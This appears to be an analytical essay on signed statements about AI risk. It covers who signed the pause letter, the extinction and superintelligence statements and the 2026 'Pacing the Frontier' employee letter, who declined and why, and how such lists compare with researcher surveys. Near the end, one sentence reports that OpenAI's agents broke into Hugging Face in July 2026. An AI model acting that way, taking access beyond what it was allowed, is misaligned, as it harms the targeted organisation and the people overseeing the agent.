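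The contributors also wanted the public to pay attention. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in new situations, would have been happy with the attention even if the moratorium failed. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement from many technology leaders that AI is too important to leave to the free market. Baeza-Yates signed partly because the letter could have an impact "given the main signatories", although the names already there hadn't changed his mind about the text.

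The signers often had more familiar dangers than extinction in mind, such as misinformation, scams, weapons, people's emotional attachment to chatbots and the power of a few large companies. Job losses came up in most of the conversations. James Koppel, a software specialist, worried most about existential risk, but Vardi said that "Doomsday is not upon us" and wanted to deal with present dangers.

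### What they agreed on

All the signers in the study wanted significant regulation of AI, but they differed enormously on how much. Perilli did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing, although he had signed a letter asking for that. He wanted outsiders to be able to examine a model's training data and methods. Koppel thought that nobody could safely build a system more powerful than GPT-4, and that even a 1% chance of human extinction was reason not to try.

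Vardi, Isola and an anonymous contributor suggested, with varying certainty, regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons. This would restrict companies far more than a six-month pause. Vardi may have wanted stricter controls than FLI did, for different reasons, though a critic who quoted only his "almost every line" might conclude that the letter went too far for him.

### What 37 answers can show

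Vardi's answer alone proves that someone could sign the pause letter while rejecting most of it. The study can't show what proportion of signers did so, because 106 of the 143 people emailed didn't reply. If "a large majority" means 30 of the 37 contributors, the share of people emailed who rejected the letter's apocalyptic fears could be anywhere from 21%, if all 106 shared those fears, to 95%, if none did.

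That range covers only early signers, many of whom FLI had approached personally. The tens of thousands who signed later through a public form may have been more enthusiastic, since nobody had personally asked them to sign. People with complicated reasons for signing may also have been more eager to explain themselves than people who simply agreed with the letter. Most of the conversations took place about a month after the letter came out. By then critics had attacked it and no laboratory had paused, so some signers may have remembered their hopes as lower than they had been.

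Struckman and Kupiec later wrote a shorter version for a computing magazine, which mentions the 37 contributors but not the 143 emails. They wrote that "many" interviewees neither expected nor advocated a pause and were not mainly worried about existential risk. This wording is weaker than the original paper's "almost none" and "a large majority", and easier to defend with so few people. It also changes the meaning slightly, because someone can think a catastrophe is possible and still worry more about something else. The short version omits the objections from Vardi and Baeza-Yates, so its readers would not learn how much a signer could disagree with the letter.

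A better study would take a random sample from the whole list and follow up with people who didn't reply. It could reuse questions from the students' form, which asked signers how well the letter reflected their thoughts, whether a moratorium was necessary and whether one would happen. Asking the last two separately would distinguish signers who wanted a pause from those who expected one.

### Employee letters and the price of signing

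When a letter comes from a company's employees, the number of people who could have signed is known, but signing may be far riskier for an employee than for a professor. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies. According to The Hill, six of the 13 stayed anonymous. If the complaint was accurate, many colleagues who agreed with the letter would have had good reason not to sign.

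The letter that OpenAI's staff sent to their board in November 2023 probably pressured people in the opposite direction. The board had just dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The staff wrote that the directors had "undermined our mission and company", demanded that they all resign and reinstate Altman, and threatened to leave. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reported that at least 725 of about 770 staff had signed, or 94%.

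The letter calling for Altman's return shows a clear consensus, but only about who should run OpenAI. Its text, reproduced by DailyAI, praises the company's work on AI safety, but people could want Altman back whether they thought AI might kill everyone or found that idea absurd.

The best-known signer was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who sat on the board and had helped to remove Altman. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported that by the following Monday he was saying he "deeply regrets" his actions and was threatening to quit. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that staff had put increasing pressure on him over the weekend to change sides. His signature may have been sincere, but it is hard to interpret because he had taken part in the decision the letter condemned.

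That report concerns a director, and doesn't show that anyone pressured ordinary employees to sign. But the number of signatures could have been enough to make them feel pressure. Once 725 of 770 people had signed, only about 45 were missing, and their colleagues could work out who they were. A new employee who didn't care much about Altman might still not have wanted to be one of the 45, particularly if Altman was likely to return.

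Staff also had money at stake. Bloomberg Law described the holding company through which OpenAI's non-profit controlled its business as "owned by employees and other investors". Employees who thought Altman's departure would damage the company could expect their own shares to lose value. They may also have believed that the board had behaved badly, and a signature doesn't show which reason mattered more. The board reinstated Altman within days, so nobody found out how many of the 725 signers would have left.

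### What the employees asked for in July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* criticises the competitive situation around AI development more than any employer. It says that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a "real risk" of progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control the results. It argues that because no company or country wants to slow down alone, society "may need the option to buy time". The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

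The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, though some news reports gave that impression. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, wrote that staff had urged the US government "to slow the pace of artificial intelligence development", but gave the real request in the next sentence. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* was more accurate, stating that the text doesn't call for a stop or a pause.

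The letter had 1,134 signers when it came out on 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison gave 1,324 on 2 August, an increase of 17% in five days. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quoted an estimate by Andrew Trask of the share of employees who had signed by the first evening:

| Company | Employees on LinkedIn | Signers | Share |
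| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
| Total | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4.2% |

These figures are rough. Trask counted signers by searching the web page for each company's name, which could count someone twice if the name also appeared in their job title. LinkedIn depends on people keeping their profiles up to date. The Google signers include people who work outside DeepMind, such as in Google's cloud business, but the employee count seems to cover only DeepMind, so DeepMind's true share is probably below 1.9%.

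At OpenAI, 94% of staff signed the 2023 letter and about 3% signed the 2026 one. The later letter had been public for less than a day when Trask counted, so the low share doesn't mean that the other 97% opposed it. thezvi thought that the organisers had concentrated on senior people, and that far more than 4% of the biggest names had signed. But the low share does make some of the praise look premature, because a few per cent of the workforce, however distinguished, can't establish a consensus. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, spoke of "such strong consensus" in an interview for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

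### Company support and proof of employment

Anthropic said it supported the petition, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed. OpenAI was vaguer, saying it believed that AI development might "at some point in the future" speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman went a little further in person, telling reporters he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow AI development, Axios reported. Meta declined to comment to Gold, and Google did not immediately respond.

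Public support from an employer makes signing safer, but it may also make people feel they ought to sign. Any such pressure at Anthropic can't have been very effective on the first day, when about nine in ten employees had not signed. Some fear of the consequences remained. In the launch-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, 24% of the signers were anonymous, including people at both OpenAI and Anthropic, though some may have just valued their privacy.

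Readers can look up many of the named signers and check where they work. For anonymous signers, the list gives only an employer. It has no "verified" labels like those FLI uses, so it doesn't show how the organisers confirmed anyone's employment. A pseudonym doesn't prove that they failed to check. One OpenAI employee known online as Roon said he had signed with his real name and the organisers had decided that "Roon" was cooler. The named signers also include a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, so it is accurate to call the signers "employees of frontier AI companies" but not "AI researchers".

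### Did the signers want a slowdown?

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signers and that "they don't want a pause". He said they were worried about how the technology was advancing and wanted the option to pause later. This fits the text, but it is a second-hand account of conversations with people he happened to know.

The signers' own comments are better evidence. In the launch-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, 70 of the 1,134 had left one, in a personal capacity. Some of them clearly wanted more than an option:

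| Signer | Employer | Opinion on slowing down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leo Gao | OpenAI | People must coordinate to slow the race if humanity is to survive |
| David Clyde | OpenAI | Every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future is frightening |
| Micah Carroll | OpenAI | The world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban |
| Jeremy Hadfield | Anthropic | The current pace isn't dangerous yet, but an option to slow down is important |
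| Danny Sawyer | Google | Pacing could do more harm than good without proper care, so research should come first |
| Dylan Moore | OpenAI | The US should keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance |
| Grace Atwood | Anthropic | Slowing down should mean shifting effort to safety, not doing less research |

Gao and Moore work for the same company and signed the same sentence, but they would probably vote differently on an actual slowdown. Several others had doubts about the sentence itself. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take or whether automated AI research was the right thing to pace. Lauren Deason of Meta thought it needed to be much clearer about what pacing means. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he distrusted what governments might do with such powerful technology.

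John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the statement to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Like some of the signers in the student study, he was thinking about the effect of the list as well as the truth of the text. He also wanted the laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms without waiting for the government.

Only 6% of the signers had commented, so the table can't show which opinion was most common. People with reservations or strong fears had more reason to comment than people who were content with the text. Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer at Google, may have had the most common motive. He wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he signed "for a very simple reason: I agree with the statement".

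O'Callahan also answered critics who accuse such signers of hyping their companies' products or seeking regulations that would shut out competitors. He believed everyone he knew on the list was sincere. His word is decent evidence about his acquaintances, but the list had more than a thousand other names, and a sincere belief can still suit the signer's employer. The critics would need evidence too, because many AI companies would benefit if people thought their models were powerful, whether or not their employees had signed anything.

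The wording allowed for this range of opinions. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence extremely dangerous, complained about the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected that readers would think of models breaking out of test environments, while signers could be thinking of machines that replace humanity. thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous on purpose but defended it, arguing that many signers would have refused a text with the word "stop". Neither claimed to have written the text, so their comments on the drafting are informed guesses. The comments show that people with very different fears found the text acceptable.

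### Choosing the least demanding reading

A sensible rule is to credit a signer with the weakest position that a sincere person could hold and still sign, unless the signer has said more. For *Pacing the Frontier*, that position is roughly that the US government should support international work on ways to pace automated AI development, in case the world needs them. Hadfield and Gao both hold that position. Gao also says in his comment that he wants a coordinated slowdown, but this is evidence only of his own view.

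Even this cautious reading will sometimes overstate how much signers support a text. The weakest sincere reading of the pause letter still includes a pause, which Baeza-Yates considered the wrong request. When signers have expressed reservations, as Dan Weld did about one of the Asilomar principles, their own words are a better guide to their views than the text. The safest conclusion from the pause letter interviews is that these signers thought AI was moving too fast and wanted people to notice.

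Supporters of a statement can easily read too much into it. thezvi wrote that the employees' letter "unmistakably" showed that many of them were terrified of what might happen next. One anonymous signer from Anthropic did use the word "terrifies", but Hadfield didn't consider the current pace dangerous, and a person could agree with the text without being terrified. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, Gottheimer (2026) said he backed the letter because of the need for "clear, mandatory rules of the road". He can support it for that reason, but the signers had asked for tools, and they disagreed about rules. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately, while Achiam hoped that any governance tools would not be "expansive or excessive".

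## People who did not sign, and opposing statements

A well-known researcher may be missing from a letter's signature list because they disagree with the letter, share its worry but reject its remedy, distrust the organiser, fear their employer's reaction or were never asked to sign. Readers tend to assume disagreement. Most people never explain why they didn't sign something.

A missing signature is much stronger evidence of disagreement if the organiser personally asked the researcher to sign. Suppose a researcher is as likely to agree with a statement as not, and nobody who disagrees signs. If one in ten of those who agree would fill in a public form, her absence lowers the chance that she agrees only from 50% to about 47%. If the organiser wrote to her personally, and eight in ten of those who agree would then sign, her absence lowers it to about 17%. Published lists don't show whom the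 organiser invited.

### Reasons people have given

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, signed the pause letter but not the 22-word extinction statement two months later, because he doubted its central claim. He told the Taipei Times (2023) that he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios weren't concrete enough. He was worried about many other harms, including disinformation in elections and people using AI to cause a crisis that escalates into nuclear war. Readers who knew only that he had declined to sign the statement might have wrongly concluded that he was optimistic about AI.

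Geoffrey Hinton thought AI posed an existential risk but did not support a pause. After he left Google, he said he hadn't signed the pause letter because Chinese developers would carry on if Americans stopped, according to a CNN report carried by the local broadcaster KTVZ. Fortune (2023) quoted him calling a pause "utterly unrealistic" while placing himself "in the camp that thinks this is an existential risk". In 2024, IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton* reported that he still didn't think slowing down would solve the problem. His job at Google may also have kept him from signing in March 2023, but it can't explain what he said after he left.

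Demis Hassabis also objected to the pause. He said that only the signers would stop and asked who would monitor them. He thought a long moratorium could make things worse, because chips and data centres would keep improving and many more people could build powerful systems once it ended. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he wanted governments to go further and shut down frontier development altogether. A count of leading figures who rejected the pause letter would include both men.

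Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the first paper cited in the pause letter, objected partly to its organiser, the Future of Life Institute (FLI). She told Reuters that the letter promoted a set of priorities and a story about AI "that benefits the supporters of FLI". Reuters noted that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. Mitchell had several other objections, so she might well have refused to sign the same text from a different organisation.

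Employees of AI companies have more to lose by signing. Max Tegmark wrote in 2025 that someone at a leading AI company had told him he would sign the superintelligence statement if he weren't afraid of the effect on his career. This account is second-hand and anonymous, as such evidence usually is. Tegmark suggested that nervous employees promise him privately to sign if enough of their colleagues did. The number each employee required, say five or ten, would in effect be that person's Granovetter threshold.

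People whom an organiser never approached are the hardest to identify, because they may not hear of a statement until it is published. When nobody from Meta appeared on the extinction statement, one supporter asked online whether the company had forbidden its staff to sign or the organisers simply had few contacts there. The list fits either explanation. The superintelligence statement is unusual because Tegmark said he had personally invited the heads of all the US frontier AI companies to sign it. He said none had accepted, so their absence was a refusal.

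Companies that don't sign a letter can publish their own position so that readers don't have to guess it. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support from Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI for the open-weights letter of July 2026. Willison noticed that Anthropic was not among the signatories. Three days later, Anthropic published a separate statement on open-weight models, and Dario Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips.

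### Ten people and four statements

The table below covers four of the main statements and shows which of ten prominent people signed each one. "Unclear" means there is no good evidence either way, and "not at launch" means reports cover only the first days.

| Person | Asilomar principles (2017) | Pause letter (March 2023) | Extinction statement (May 2023) | Superintelligence statement (October 2025) |
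| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stuart Russell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Elon Musk | Yes | Yes | Not at launch | No |
| Gary Marcus | Unclear | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Demis Hassabis | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Ilya Sutskever | Yes | Not at launch | Yes | Unclear |
| Sam Altman | Unclear | No | Yes | No |
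| Dario Amodei | Unclear | No | Yes | No |
| Yann LeCun | Yes | No | No | Unclear |

The Asilomar entries rely on *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, an encyclopedia article that names only some of the signers, so someone it doesn't name may still have signed. Sutskever's entry for the pause letter is based on The Decoder's report that nobody from OpenAI was on the list at launch. The Center for AI Safety names the signers of the extinction statement, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* confirmed that LeCun was not among them.

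*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) named Bengio, Hinton and Russell as signers of the superintelligence statement. Futurism's *Steves Unite* listed Altman, Amodei and Musk among the notable absentees. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported that LeCun had called Amodei's warnings "intellectually dishonest", but did not report whether LeCun had signed.

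All six people with a known entry for the Asilomar principles signed them. Three of the six (Bengio, Russell and Musk) later signed the pause letter, and four (Bengio, Russell, Hassabis and Sutskever) signed the extinction statement. Taken alone, the Asilomar list would suggest that LeCun and Bengio agree about AI, and the extinction statement would suggest the same of Altman and Russell.

The statements don't form a neat scale from mild to strong, where everyone who signed a strong one also signed the milder ones. Marcus and Musk signed the pause letter but not the extinction statement, while Hinton, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei did the reverse. The pause letter calls for more action, but the extinction statement puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. Someone worried mainly about disinformation could want the pause and find that comparison absurd.

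The superintelligence statement divided the people who had signed the extinction statement. Three professors (one retired) signed it, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic did not. Self-interest is an obvious explanation, since the statement would prohibit something their companies are trying to build. They would probably cite the difficulty of getting everyone to stop. The post *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* points out that Musk, Hassabis and Amodei have all said in some form that they would slow down if they could.

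Hinton's two choices are harder to reconcile. He rejected a six-month pause because he thought China would not stop, then signed a call for a prohibition on superintelligence, which China could also ignore. He may have changed his mind, or he may think governments are more likely to agree to ban superintelligence than to halt current work.

Some people changed jobs between statements, which a list does not show. Taylor (2023), in *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’*, reported that Musk had launched his own AI company, xAI, by July 2023, less than four months after signing a letter asking laboratories to pause. Mustafa Suleyman signed the extinction statement as head of the start-up Inflection AI, and was running Microsoft's AI division by the time the superintelligence statement came out without his signature. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the company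 Safe Superintelligence, so it would be interesting to know whether he signed the superintelligence statement.

Amodei refused to sign the pause letter in 2023, but Fortune named him among the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. He may have changed his mind, but he could have supported the employees' request in 2023 and still opposed the pause.

### Critics of the pause letter

On 31 March 2023, three days after the pause letter came out, the four researchers listed on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper published a reply through DAIR (2023), the research institute Timnit Gebru founded. They considered the letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary. In their view, talk of such minds shifts responsibility from companies to machines and distracts people from how companies are already exploiting workers, taking data without permission, spreading synthetic media and concentrating power.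 They wanted laws requiring developers to disclose their training data and holding them accountable for what their systems produce. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering chatbot outputs.

The four authors exaggerated when they wrote that the letter addressed none of these harms. FLI had asked about machine-made propaganda and called for watermarking and liability for harm caused by AI. But it did not mention exploited workers or stolen data, and the letter's most memorable passages were about losing control of civilisation. The four agreed with several of the recommendations, including watermarking, and agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. They were arguably closer to the letter's policies than some of its signers, such as Ricardo Baeza-Yates.

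Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, went through the letter's worries one at a time in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. For each they named a present problem that they thought it obscured:

- On misinformation, they were less worried about floods of propaganda than about people relying on tools that make mistakes.
- On jobs, they thought companies were more likely to exploit people's labour and gain power over them than to automate all work.
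- On safety, they pointed to security flaws, such as chatbots that leak personal data, instead of a loss of control.

They also doubted that anyone could contain AI as governments have contained nuclear weapons or human cloning, because language models are much cheaper to build and many people know how to build them. This is a good argument against a permanent ban but a weaker one against a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, which only a few companies could have trained at the time.

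Other critics questioned the signers' motives. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, shared several of the letter's concerns about risk but argued that a limit set at GPT-4 would mainly hold back OpenAI while its rivals caught up. Some signers did work for rivals, including three DeepMind researchers, and Musk soon became a rival himself. Bengio and Russell were university professors with no competing product. The pause could still have been a good idea even if every executive on the list had signed for commercial reasons.

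Signers and organisers answered some of these criticisms. Russell complained in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About* that people had mistaken the letter for a ban on AI research. The text supports him, since FLI had written that it did not mean "a pause on AI development in general". Tegmark responded to the researchers whose work FLI had cited by saying that FLI was claiming their support only for the sentence with the citation. Bengio told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune, that his main concern was people using AI to destabilise democracies, mount cyberattacks and spread disinformation. That makes it hard to portray him as preoccupied with science fiction, but it doesn't address the complaint about what the letter emphasised.

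In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi recalled that he had declined to sign the letter because he found it deeply flawed, but had been glad it existed. He later decided he had been wrong to be glad, because opponents had spent years using the letter to claim that anyone worried about advanced AI must want an immediate pause. He also thought it had weakened the extinction statement, which he did sign.

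The extinction statement drew similar objections. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* cited critics who pointed to exploited labour, stolen data and environmental harm from AI. Hassabis has since said that he would have liked an extra sentence about AI's benefits, but signed because he thought it important for credible people to oppose the idea that there was no risk at all. He named LeCun as someone who had spread that idea, and added that nobody knew the percentage risk.

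### The British letter

The best-known opposing letter came from BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, a professional body formerly called the British Computer Society. BCS wrote and circulated it to counter "AI doom" before Britain hosted an international AI safety summit in autumn 2023. The letter begins with the claim that "AI is not an existential threat to humanity" and predicts that AI will be a force for good if people make the right decisions about it. It argues that the UK can lead in setting professional and technical standards, supported by a code of conduct and properly funded regulation.

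According to BCS's *The future of AI*, 1,374 people had signed by 14 July 2023, five weeks after the first invitations. Taylor reported that most were based in the UK. BCS has about 70,000 members, so at most about 2% of them had signed.

BCS named only some of the signers who had agreed to publication, and nobody outside BCS can check the rest. The named signers include well-established AI researchers, such as Alan Bundy and Austin Tate of Edinburgh, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, but also a health service executive, a professor of immersive art and someone from the Department for Work and Pensions. Several hold posts at BCS, including its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, so they can hardly count as independent supporters.

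Parmar nevertheless claimed the letter showed that "the tech community doesn't believe" in a nightmare ending with robot overlords. The 1,374 signatures can't show that, although Bundy's signature alone refutes the idea that every AI researcher fears extinction.

Some signers may have been thinking mainly about standards. BCS's form, *Sign our open letter on the future of AI*, stated that signers agreed the UK could help lead on international standards for AI. That summary left out existential risk, although the letter printed below it opened with the subject. An IT professional who wanted better qualifications in the industry might have signed without thinking much about the letter's first sentence.

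Whether someone could consistently sign both the BCS letter and the extinction statement depends on how they read "not an existential threat". If it means that the risk is zero or negligible, they could not, because there would be no reason to make reducing it a global priority. But the sentence goes on to add a condition about getting decisions right, and a generous reader could apply that condition to the whole sentence. Airline passengers may reasonably believe that flying is no threat to their lives and also want regulators to prioritise preventing crashes, since that is part of what makes flying safe. Someone who thinks about AI in this way could sign both texts, though the letter's grammar and publicity both support reading it as a flat denial.

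It is easier to reconcile with the Asilomar principles, which people can sign without thinking the risk is large. Ansgar Koene, an AI ethics specialist at the accounting firm EY, is on both lists.

BCS also rejected the pause, arguing that some countries and organisations would not comply and that bad actors would gain an advantage. Hinton had given much the same reason, although he thought the danger was existential and BCS denied it. People who disagree about extinction can agree on policy. For example, Encode AI, a youth-led campaign group, published a list of supporters that includes Floridi, Marcus and Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation wrote the extinction statement.

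### Objections to the superintelligence statement

Critics of the superintelligence statement have focused on how a prohibition would work. thezvi, who signed it, collected much of the debate. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, called the statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that stopping every country from building superintelligence would take global coordination, and that a global body strong enough to enforce the ban could itself be dangerous. A text that spelled this out would be much less pleasant to sign. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, endorsed Ball's view and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. That description is unfair, since the statement covers only superintelligence, which Krishnan doesn't expect soon.

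Supporters replied that people can agree on a goal before they agree on a mechanism. Tegmark compared the statement to early calls to ban child labour, made before anyone had settled the legal definition of "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to enforce. The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague statements of intent because they show that many people care, and experts can then propose specific plans. He also asked why even Ball's version of the ban would be worse than doing nothing.

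The statement's supporters haven't always agreed on what it asks for. In FLI's press release, Hardin quoted Tegmark as saying that experts "want to ban" superintelligence, and Russell as saying that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Russell saw it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. The two descriptions can be reconciled, because a ban that ends once a technology is safe works much like a safety requirement, but critics could reasonably wonder which one they were being asked to support.

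Much therefore depends on the conditions for lifting the prohibition. One of thezvi's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever had a scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. thezvi doubted that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe, and thought the realistic aim was to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Ball said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. The "until proven safe" part troubled him, and he couldn't see how existing research could continue under that condition. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised because he had assumed that FLI added the conditions to win over people like Ball.

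## Comparing signature lists with surveys of researchers

The superintelligence statement's prohibition depends on scientific consensus, which someone would have to measure. Another signature list wouldn't measure it. A survey could come closer, because its organizers define a group in advance, ask everyone in it the same question, and count those who disagree as well as those who agree.

An event at Harvard University shows how much the choice of group matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers asked their audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, a question adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The average answer was 50.5% from the audience and 16.2% from the researchers. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are probably more worried than average, as are people who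 sign letters about it. Some of the gap has other causes. The organisers had changed the wording slightly, their audience answered more than two years later, and many of its members may not have been AI researchers.

Interviews with people inside the companies have a similar problem. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described videos in which the non-profit Palisade Research interviewed twelve current and former employees of AI laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented, so the videos are not good evidence of what the interviewees' colleagues think.

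### The 2023 survey of 2,778 authors

The best-known survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has repeated it several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third round, from October 2023. The team invited people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, five conferences and a journal. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team contacted 20,066 researchers, and 2,778 responded, or 15% of the 18,459 with working email addresses.

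The team also preregistered the survey, which means it published its analysis plan beforehand. This makes it harder to pick the most striking comparison after seeing the answers.

For one question, respondents estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Among the 1,321 people who answered, the median was 5%. The mean was much higher because some people gave very high answers. The question covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, as well as extinction, though news reports often shorten the result to a 5% chance of extinction.

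In the same survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Someone who holds both views could sign the extinction statement without contradiction, so signing it doesn't necessarily mean expecting a catastrophe.

### The 2024 survey, published in 2026

AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes this round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 round had many more respondents.

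According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, or 10%, but nearly a quarter were from people it had invited by mistake, and removing them left 1,580. Even a survey that defines its group carefully can therefore have trouble reaching only that group.

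On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median was 10%, twice the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18.3%, up 2.1 percentage points. The doubling of the median overstates the change, because people tend to answer with round numbers like 5% and 10%, and the median can jump from one to the other when only a few of them change their minds. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%. If a couple of people in every hundred had answered 5% instead, the combined median would have been below 10%.

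Researchers worried more about other things. AI Impacts asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and Portfolio gave the shares answering "substantial" or "extreme":

| Scenario | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
| Dangerous groups gain powerful tools, authoritarian rulers control populations, or inequality grows | 69–72% each |
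| A very powerful AI has badly set goals | 46% |

These figures fit the interviews with early signers of the pause letter, many of whom worried more about misinformation and misuse than about extinction.

The researchers also answered before OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 and before that month's employee letter. Opinion may have shifted a lot since then.

### Researchers who did not answer

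Nine out of ten researchers invited to the 2024 survey did not respond. Their views are unknown, like those of people who don't sign a letter, and may differ from the views of those who answered.

When Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results from *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* on a forum, a reader suspected that many researchers who weren't worried about AI hadn't opened the survey, and would have answered differently from those who did. Someone replied that this effect was unlikely to be very large, because AI Impacts had described the survey as being about progress in AI, not danger.

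If researchers who give at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment were twice as likely as everyone else to respond in 2024, their true share would be 34%, not 51%. If they were three times as likely, it would be 26%. Worried researchers may instead be less likely to respond, because they are tired of the subject. If they were half as likely, their true share would be 68%. In all three cases, thousands of published researchers would still take the risk seriously, but they would be a majority only in the last.

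People who run surveys can at least check for some of these differences, because they know whom they invited. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) compared respondents and non-respondents to a 2019 survey. The respondents had lower h-indexes, a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often others cite that work, and were more likely to work at universities. A survey with this pattern will miss some of the most eminent researchers and some people in companies, two groups that organisers of open letters try hard to recruit.

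Survey coverage of company researchers has probably become worse. Portfolio reported that AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. Although its signers were self-selected, *Pacing the Frontier* may be a better guide to what people at OpenAI or Anthropic think than a survey that hardly reached them.

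A large sample doesn't solve the problem either. Cian O'Donovan of University College London and his colleagues received answers from more than 4,000 AI researchers for a survey published in 2025, but only about 4% of the people they contacted responded.

| Survey | People contacted | Answers | Response rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021)) | 3,030 authors from two machine-learning conferences | 524 | 17% |
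| AI Impacts, 2023 | 18,459 authors from six venues | 2,778 | 15% |
| AI Impacts, 2024, as Portfolio reported | 19,874 authors from six venues | 2,052, including people invited by mistake | 10% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025 | Roughly 100,000 AI researchers, calculated from the other two figures | Over 4,000 | About 4% |

Reviewers disagree about which way such samples lean. The forum reader feared that they include too many worried people, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Both could be right, since the same person can expect rapid progress and be frightened by it.

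A survey with a 10% response rate is still much better than a letter for estimating what most researchers think. The invitation to a survey about AI progress doesn't reveal which answer the organisers want. The organisers of a letter state their conclusion and ask people to sign if they agree, so nearly everyone who disagrees is bound to be missing from the list.

### How the wording changes the answer

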